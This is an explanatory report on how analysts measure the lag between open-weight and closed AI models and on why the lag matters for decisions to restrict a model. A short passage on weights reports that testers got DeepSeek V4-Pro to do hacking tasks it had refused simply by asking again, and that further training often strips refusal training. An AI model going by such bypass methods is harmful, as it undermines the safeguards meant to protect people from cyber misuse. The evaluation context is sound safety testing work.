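# Measuring the capability gap between open and closed AI models for decisions on restricting a model

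## Open models, closed models and the question a regulator faces

The capability gap between open and closed AI models is the difference between what the best freely downloadable models and the best proprietary ones can do. Governments took a practical interest in it in 2026, when a few closed models became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers, and then the US government, limited who could use them. Such limits may achieve little if anyone can soon download another model that does the same things. People disagree about how soon that happens and how much it matters.

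### Weights, and two ways to release them

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them, using a vast quantity of text and practice tasks, until the model's output improves. To run the finished model, a computer does arithmetic on a request using these weights. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and they fit in a large file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, a comparison of large open models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without anything more from the developer.

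An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs on servers that the developer or its licensed partners control. Users can send it requests through a website or programming interface and receive answers, but they cannot download its parameters.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", though news reports often use the two interchangeably. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model as well as run it. Few leading models meet that standard. Weights also come with licences. Some, like the one on DeepSeek's models, permit nearly everything, while others set conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate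 agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million, and Meta's licences forbid certain uses. As Lambert notes, courts have yet to test many of these terms, and a licence, as a contract, does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, keep records, ban an account, fix a safeguard after someone gets around it, or switch the model off. Filters, monitoring and account controls are system-level safeguards, which are separate from the model's weights.

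Publishing a model's weights ends that control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release "these options are lost permanently". People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A developer that regrets a release can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it cannot delete the copies other people hold.

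Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this protection stays in the weights, so a downloaded model will still refuse some harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which AISI says is often an easy way to reverse refusal training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without further training by asking again a few times.

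Hardware is more of an obstacle. Few individuals own machines that can run a model with trillions of parameters, but users can rent such machines or use one of the roughly twenty companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. A host may add its own filters, but a user who dislikes them can choose another host.

The same loss of control is a large part of why open models attract legitimate users. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending data to an outside company, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear when a supplier revises its products. AISI counts these as benefits, along with safety research that requires access to the weights. It does some of this research itself.

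### Who supplies the leading open models

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, Meta and the French company Mistral account for six of the seven entries up to July 2024. Chinese developers account for ten of the eleven since then, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that publishing weights is the norm among Chinese laboratories, and that developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has released the weights of some of its flagship models.

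Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

American companies are releasing open models again. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks (Amazon, 2026). Customers can download its weights from Hugging Face, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data (Millward, 2026). In Amazon's comparison table, Ergo beats open models from Meta (Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra) and Mistral on every public test except GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which the Mistral and Meta models score slightly higher. It trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of the nine public tests. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro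 first among large open models, followed by Tencent's Hy4, Ergo and a DeepSeek model.

An order from a regulator in Washington to Anthropic or OpenAI binds an American company that runs its own servers. But most leading open models are developed in another country, and their weights are already on computers all over the world.

### Benchmarks, the frontier and the bodies that measure the gap

Evaluators have to test both models before they can say that one trails the other. They often do this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AISI, for instance, uses 70 short cybersecurity tasks in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation, grouped by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen require only a general technical background, and eight would normally require a specialist with ten or more years in the field. Each model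 gets five attempts at every task and can process up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Its score is its average success rate. AISI now has 96 such tasks but still uses these 70 to compare new models with old ones, because scores on different sets of tasks would not be comparable.

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. In practice, each kind of task has its own frontier, and a model's distance from it varies so much between tasks that one benchmark can be a poor guide to another. In Amazon's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, on the first try, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 solves 75.2%. In the same table, the two models score 35.7% and 70.2% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work.

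The word "released" also matters in that definition, because developers finish models before they offer them to anyone, and some may keep a strong one back. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, suggested in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a WIRED story of June 2026, that other companies probably had capabilities like those of Anthropic's restricted models and were holding them in reserve. Outsiders can seldom check such a guess, so published estimates of the gap mostly concern models that people outside the developer can use or test.

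Three bodies produce many of the estimates that policymakers cite:

- Epoch AI is an independent research group. It tracks how far open models are behind and how fast frontier performance becomes widely accessible. The studies on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page run from early 2025 to October 2026 and range from general capability to cyber attack and, in one case, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.
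- AISI has followed the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It published its first analysis of the open–closed gap in July 2026, with an estimate for cyber skills of four to seven months.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models from inside the Commerce Department, which is also the department that administers most US export controls.

### How developers and governments restrict a closed model

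The lightest restriction leaves the model on sale and blocks some requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Flagged requests went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user could continue. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic accepted these false alarms so that it could launch earlier. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

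A stricter approach limits who gets the full capability. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity blocks lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November 2026 this had become a standing arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists, with a default requirement that Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

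Staged release restricts access at first and widens it later. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a few government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, but said that general release would follow within weeks and that it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

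An export licence requirement is a stronger measure because it is legally binding. The US Commerce Department can require a company to obtain a licence before sending a technology abroad or giving a foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The rules are awkward to apply to a closed model because its users receive only its answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines whether a letter that names the models themselves, rather than particular outputs, can count as controlling an export.

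Withdrawal is the heaviest restriction because nobody outside the developer can use the model. A developer may choose to withdraw a model, or may have to because it cannot comply with a narrower order any other way. In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not tell foreign nationals from its American users.

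All of these measures rely on the developer controlling the servers that run the model, and the publisher of an open-weight model has given up that control.

### The futility argument

That difference is the starting point for the most common objection to restricting a closed model. It has four premises:

1. An open-weight model that is equally capable will arrive soon.
2. The people who would have misused the closed model will switch to the open one.
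3. Restriction prevents little harm in the meantime.
4. Restriction costs more than it prevents.

These premises imply that the restriction is not worth imposing. The conclusion depends mainly on comparing the restriction's drawbacks with the harm it would prevent, and the other premises are reasons to think it would prevent little harm.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind and concludes that a ban can at best delay the problem briefly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also puts the gap at no more than a year. Some critics go further and say that equal models already exist. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) covers an open letter from security specialists, who wrote that others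 could replicate the capability at issue with several available models, including a Chinese Kimi model. Schneier adds that a smaller, cheaper model can reach a similar level with a better harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work.

Critics seldom spell out the claim that a criminal who loses access to one model will switch to an open one. It assumes that the open model works for the task this particular person has in mind, at a cost and level of skill that he or she can manage.

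The disagreement about the time before open models match closed ones is mostly about how people would use it. Schneier grants that a delay might be useful if societies used it to work out a common response, but doubts that they will. AISI treats the same months as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

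Some of the harm from restricting a model falls on those defenders. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Chris Wysopal, cofounder of the security firm Veracode, who would ask whether a specific restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Alex Stamos, another security specialist, told Axios that it was dangerous to shut down the best American models during a race to fix software flaws.

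In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to the Commerce Secretary, four members of Congress asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, or whether other public models, "including open weight models", had it too. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard and, if so, what the results were. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI can help with the comparison because they test models side by side, but they mostly report the gap as a number of months.

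## What "months behind" measures

The lag in months is the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model first reaching it. To find it, an analyst plots the best score that closed models had reached by each date, does the same for open-weight models, and measures the horizontal distance between the two lines. The vertical distance is the capability difference, which is the number of points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date.

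The lag in months can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same or grows. People who argue about whether open models are "catching up" do not always say which they mean.

### How speed turns a difference into a lag

Let C be the best closed score on some date and O the best open-weight score. The capability difference is D = C − O. The lag L is the time since closed models first reached O. In that time the closed frontier climbed from O to C, which is D points, so if it climbed at an average speed of v points a month, then

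L = D / v

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, can show how much the speed of progress matters. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that, in theory, a point stands for the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is necessary for converting points into months. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this ability, the estimate was 6 points a year. An open model that is 8 points behind its closed rival therefore lags by about seven months at the newer speed and sixteen months at the older one, although the capability gap is the same in both cases.

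A shorter lag is weak evidence that open developers are catching up. If open and closed models both start to improve twice as fast and stay 8 points apart, the lag halves.

The reverse happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year. During that time, an open model just short of GPT-4 fell another day behind every day, even though the capability gap between them stayed the same. No later model has led for much more than three months. Because developers release models one at a time, the frontier advances in steps, and the formula is only accurate as an average over several releases.

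### Where the clock starts

Because of the steps, an open model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier closed model, so the analyst also has to choose which closed release to count the months from. Suppose closed models score 100 in January, 106 in March and 112 in June, and the first open-weight model appears in July with a score of 107.

| What the analyst times | Closed model that starts the clock | Lag in July |
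|---|---|---|
| First closed model to match the open model's 107 | June (112) | 1 month |
| First closed model to reach a threshold of 105 | March (106) | 4 months |
| First closed model to reach a threshold of 100 | January (100) | 6 months |

All of these figures are correct. The one-month figure is the time since a closed developer first offered a model at least as good as the open one. The six-month figure is how long people waited for an open model that scores 100. If a government had restricted the January model because a score of 100 was dangerous, it would have kept that capability from the public for six months.

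The one-month figure is also unstable. If the open model had scored 106, its lag would be four months. If it had scored 112, it would have matched the best closed model, but its lag would still be one month. One way around this is to report a range and a trend, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) does. The range runs from the lag behind the closed model just above the open one to the lag behind the closed model just below it, here one to four months. A straight line between the March and June scores would pass 107 in mid-March, giving a lag of three and a half months.

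Real figures can vary even more, as they do for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 71 days behind, counting from the first closed model to reach its score. TIME reported that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model of the day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the lag zero. The 71-day and zero figures come from different indexes, while the 16-month figure differs mostly because it measures how long an older level of capability was available only in closed models.

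*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team behind the machine-learning test WeirdML, uses score thresholds, spaced five percentage points apart on most benchmarks. It measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. A single strong open release can therefore end several waits that began at different times, and the analysis counts the long ones that a first-match figure leaves out. The method also favors closed models. The first model to cross a threshold was probably a bit lucky, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

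### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, about 4.3 months later. The WeirdML team asks whether that was the lag in September or in January. It was the lag in January if we use a backward-looking measure, which is the time since closed models were at the level of the best open model of the day. A forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to reach the level of the best closed model of the day, so by that measure the 4.3 months was the lag in September.

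A regulator deciding whether to restrict a new model needs the forward-looking lag, but nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, because nobody could have known in September 2024 what would happen the following January. The backward-looking lag is the capability difference divided by how fast closed models have been improving. The forward-looking lag is the same difference divided by how fast open models will improve, since they are the ones that have to catch up. If open models improve more slowly than closed models have, the wait will be longer than the backward-looking lag.

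A backward-looking lag also does not depend on how good the newest closed model is. In the toy example, if the June model had scored 150 instead of 112, the open model would still be one month behind in July, but the capability difference would be 43 points instead of 5. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 for a limited group of users, is a real example. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, and gave Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, announced in July, a preliminary 155.5. Adding Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because other closed models had passed Kimi K3's level before Mythos Preview came out. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models were about six months behind looking back, but would take eleven months from Mythos Preview's launch to reach its level.

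Backward-looking lags also depend on the day of measurement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka found that the first closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 64 days earlier, which is the release lag. By December 3, the standing lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

Neither number measures how long only closed models had a given capability. Since Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, the earlier Claude Fable 5 must have scored lower. Fable 5 came out on June 9, so an open model overtook it on this index within 148 days. If no other open model reached Fable 5's score sooner, a restriction on Fable 5 would have applied to a capability that only closed models had for almost five months, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro's release lag was only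 two months.

### Epoch AI's estimates of general capability

Epoch AI's May 2026 study, which covers January 1 to May 28, put the average lag at four months. For each day in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the four-month figure is the average over all the days. The average includes the days between open releases, so it is an average standing lag and is longer than an average of release lags would be.

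Whether a closed model is "significantly better" depends on how uncertain the ECI scores are, since a different set of benchmark results would give somewhat different scores. To measure this uncertainty, the researchers used a method called the bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a random sample from all their benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score from each sample. They treated the open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

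That rule is generous, because an open model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still count as level. If the open model's central estimate must instead be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

Allowing for error makes sense, though, because a small change in a model's score can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro, released on April 24, 2026, has a score of 149.2. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on August 7, 2025, so a literal reading puts V4-Pro 260 days behind, or about eight and a half months. But the 90% interval for V4-Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2. If its score were just over one point higher, still well within that interval, it would pass both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The lag would then be counted from Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and would fall by more than three months, to 157 days.

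The better rule depends on the decision. The four-month figure is more useful to someone worried that an open model may already match a restricted one, because it counts every plausible match. The six-month figure is closer to the time until an open model is probably as good.

The same study found an average capability difference of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months, close to the six months under the strict rule. The frontier was moving faster than usual at the time, gaining 6.6 points in the four and a half months between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, 8 points would take a little over five months.

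Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

An earlier study, from October 2025, reported a lag of three months, but the one-month difference is weak evidence that the gap has widened. Epoch AI's more exact figure in October was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which easily includes four. The capability difference was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The October study covered January 2023 onwards, including a period in 2024 when the gap closed completely. The May study covered only five months. In October, the researchers measured the horizontal distance at each score level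 and averaged over levels, whereas in May they averaged over days, which gives extra weight to long waits for a better open model. Epoch AI calls the newer gap only "slightly larger".

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This is a gap between countries, not between open and closed models, so Chinese closed models can shorten it and American open-weight models such as Llama do not.

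### Estimates from Artificial Analysis's indexes

Artificial Analysis publishes two general indexes with similar names. Its Intelligence Index currently combines nine tests, and the selection changes from version to version. Its Progress Index is a separate estimate on a scale that Artificial Analysis says "stays consistent over time", so that people can compare models released years apart.

Raschka used the Progress Index for that reason. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Ergo was 175 days behind, or about six months, when its weights came out on December 1, and 177 days behind two days later. Among earlier models, DeepSeek-R1 had a release lag of 130 days and Kimi K3 had a release lag of 95 days.

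Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, also put Ergo six months behind. Lambert said that American open models had usually trailed by eight or nine months and Chinese ones by four to six, depending on the measure, so Ergo was the first American model to fall within the Chinese range. Lambert named GPT-5.5 as the closed model Ergo had overtaken. Counting from GPT-5.5's release in April, instead of from the first model to match Ergo, would give a gap of more than seven months.

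The Intelligence Index tends to produce shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reached the open model's score to the open model's release. Only the 23 of 324 open models that had beaten every earlier open model were counted, and their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. yaroslavvb notes that this is the gap at a given capability level, and that the frontier was further away, with GLM-5.2 scoring 51 and Claude Fable 5 scoring 60.

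The same rule gives very different lags for the same models when applied to the ECI scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September.

| Open-weight model | Date in 2026 | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 24 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

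The Kimi K3 figure for the Intelligence Index is the lower end of scaling01's range, which goes up to 1.6 months. Both columns use the same definition of lag and the same release dates, but the lag is two to four times as long on the ECI. Small errors in the scores can explain some of this difference, as the error in V4-Pro's score does, but all three models are further behind on the ECI.

The most likely explanation is that the indexes test different things. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index when Kimi K3 came out, and Kimi K3 was strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single "distance" because this hides which capabilities the models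 cover. Someone deciding whether to restrict a coding model could reasonably give the Intelligence Index more weight. The ECI is a better guide to AI capability in general because it draws on a wider range of tests.

### Extending the trend

People are often tempted to extend a trend in lags to the date when the lag reaches zero. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did this in June 2026 with the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, accompanied the forecast with a joke about the end of civilisation.

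Later in the post, Dborin undermines this forecast by repeating the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and averaging the lags. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Dborin concluded that the data could support a prediction of either parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag, depending on the measure.

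On the forecast date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind in Raschka's comparison. The test is not quite fair, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin's line was based on the Intelligence Index. The flat line still looks like the better forecast, though it was also off, since 93 days is shorter than five months.

A straight line is also an odd model of a lag. If it reaches zero on December 3, it implies that open models will pull further ahead every day after that, which nothing in the data suggests. A line through release lags also leaves out the time between releases, when the standing lag grows by a day every day. It makes more sense to fit a curve to each group's scores and see whether the curves meet, as scaling01 did for Chinese and American models in July. Those curves meet in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, a year later than Dborin's date, and never meet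 on the ECI.

Analysts disagree on whether the lag has been growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. According to *How far behind are open models?*, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 a month later, in January 2025, and has been growing since. Because the estimates depend so much on the choice of benchmarks, these trends are not a sound basis for predicting when open models will catch up.

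Forecasts for a particular closed model are more useful, but they can err in the other direction, by overestimating the wait. scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's estimated level around March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June, and put Fable 5 at almost the same level as Mythos Preview. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on November 4, 2026. If that result carried over to the ECI, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview after seven months instead of the forecast eleven. It may not, because Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI.

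## Placing models on one capability scale

Tracking a gap over several years requires a scale that covers both the weakest and the strongest models of the period, which no single benchmark provides. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. In the May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), all four models scored between 90% and 100% on the three mathematics tests. Hard tests can fail to separate older models because those models all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath.

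Analysts also seldom have results for old and new models on the same test. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, even after excluding models with three scores or fewer. Even a single evaluator's tests change quickly. CAISI used eight benchmarks to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but only four of them were in its results table for V4 Pro five months later.

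### Item response theory

Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory (IRT), and the Stanford AIMS Lab dates its simplest version, the Rasch model, to 1960. Every test-taker has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

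This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. The odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), so one more unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7 on every task.

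Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so the analyst uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. Suppose all the tasks on an old test have difficulty 0. Model A solves 50% of them, so its ability is 0. Model B solves 88%, so its ability is 2. B solves only 27% of a new test, so the new tasks have difficulty 3. A recent model, C, solves 73% of the new test, so its ability is 4. A and C have no test in common, but C is four units ahead, and the formula predicts that C would solve 98% of the old test.

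The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B, so an error in B's results would also shift C's place on the scale. Real data sets have many such links, but they have few models compared with the number of students who take an exam. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The estimation tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

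### Scoring whole benchmarks

IRT needs each model's result on each task, and for many benchmarks only the average score is available. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI adapted for the ECI, gets around this by treating a whole benchmark as if it were one task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope, α, reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability lets a model go from solving some of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating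 models whose capability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range of capability.

Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed reference points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

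Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, so they capture something beyond the benchmarks used to calculate them. One weakness is that the weights depend partly on how questions happen to be divided into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, the same questions would count twice as much.

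### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI applied IRT to individual tasks from nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out setup mistakes.

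| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
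| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests models on rewriting command-line programs in another programming language.

Each domain had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within a domain. Among these nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each counted three times as much as each mathematics test because they were alone in their domains. To put older models on the same scale, CAISI fitted its statistical model to data from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, with 95% margins of 27 or 28 points. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and concluded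 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

In DeepSeek's technical report, however, V4 Pro was about as capable on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's own table supports part of that. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and comes within five points on two more. The 199-point difference in their overall scores comes mostly from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 percentage points. DeepSeek's report included none of these three results, and DeepSeek could not have run PortBench. So the two-month and eight-month figures come from different sets of tasks, and the dispute is about which set is a better guide to what the model can do.

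### What a difference of 460 points means

The scores are on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a difference of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400).

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, a 93% chance. The same multiplication raises the chance of success less on easy tasks and more on fairly hard ones.

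| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is about 40 points either way, and the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

These figures apply to single tasks and would be misleading for a benchmark average. In CAISI's table, the largest odds ratio between the two models is only about five, on CTF-Archive-Diamond (leaving aside OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes the ratio infinite). This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are 400 points below V4 Pro's level and half are 400 points above it. V4 Pro would solve 91% of the easy half and 9% of the hard half, or 50% overall. GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 59%, or 79% overall. That is well below the 93% expected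 on a single task that V4 Pro solves half the time, even though GPT-5.5's odds of success are still fourteen times V4 Pro's on every task. A mixture of difficulties can't explain why the two models tie on PUMaC when they are 460 points apart. Either that test has become too easy, or V4 Pro is better at mathematics than its overall score implies.

### What a single ability score assumes

A scale that gives each model a single ability score assumes that a model ahead on one kind of task is ahead on every other kind, apart from chance. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may be reasonable for language models because they all first learn to predict internet text, and this shared training may dominate their results. The argument is weaker for current models, which developers train extensively on particular skills such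 as coding.

Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption of a single capability number is false, but use it for simplicity. In their data, for example, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four abilities per model. This can describe a specialised model better, but it doesn't give a single ranking from which to estimate the gap in months.

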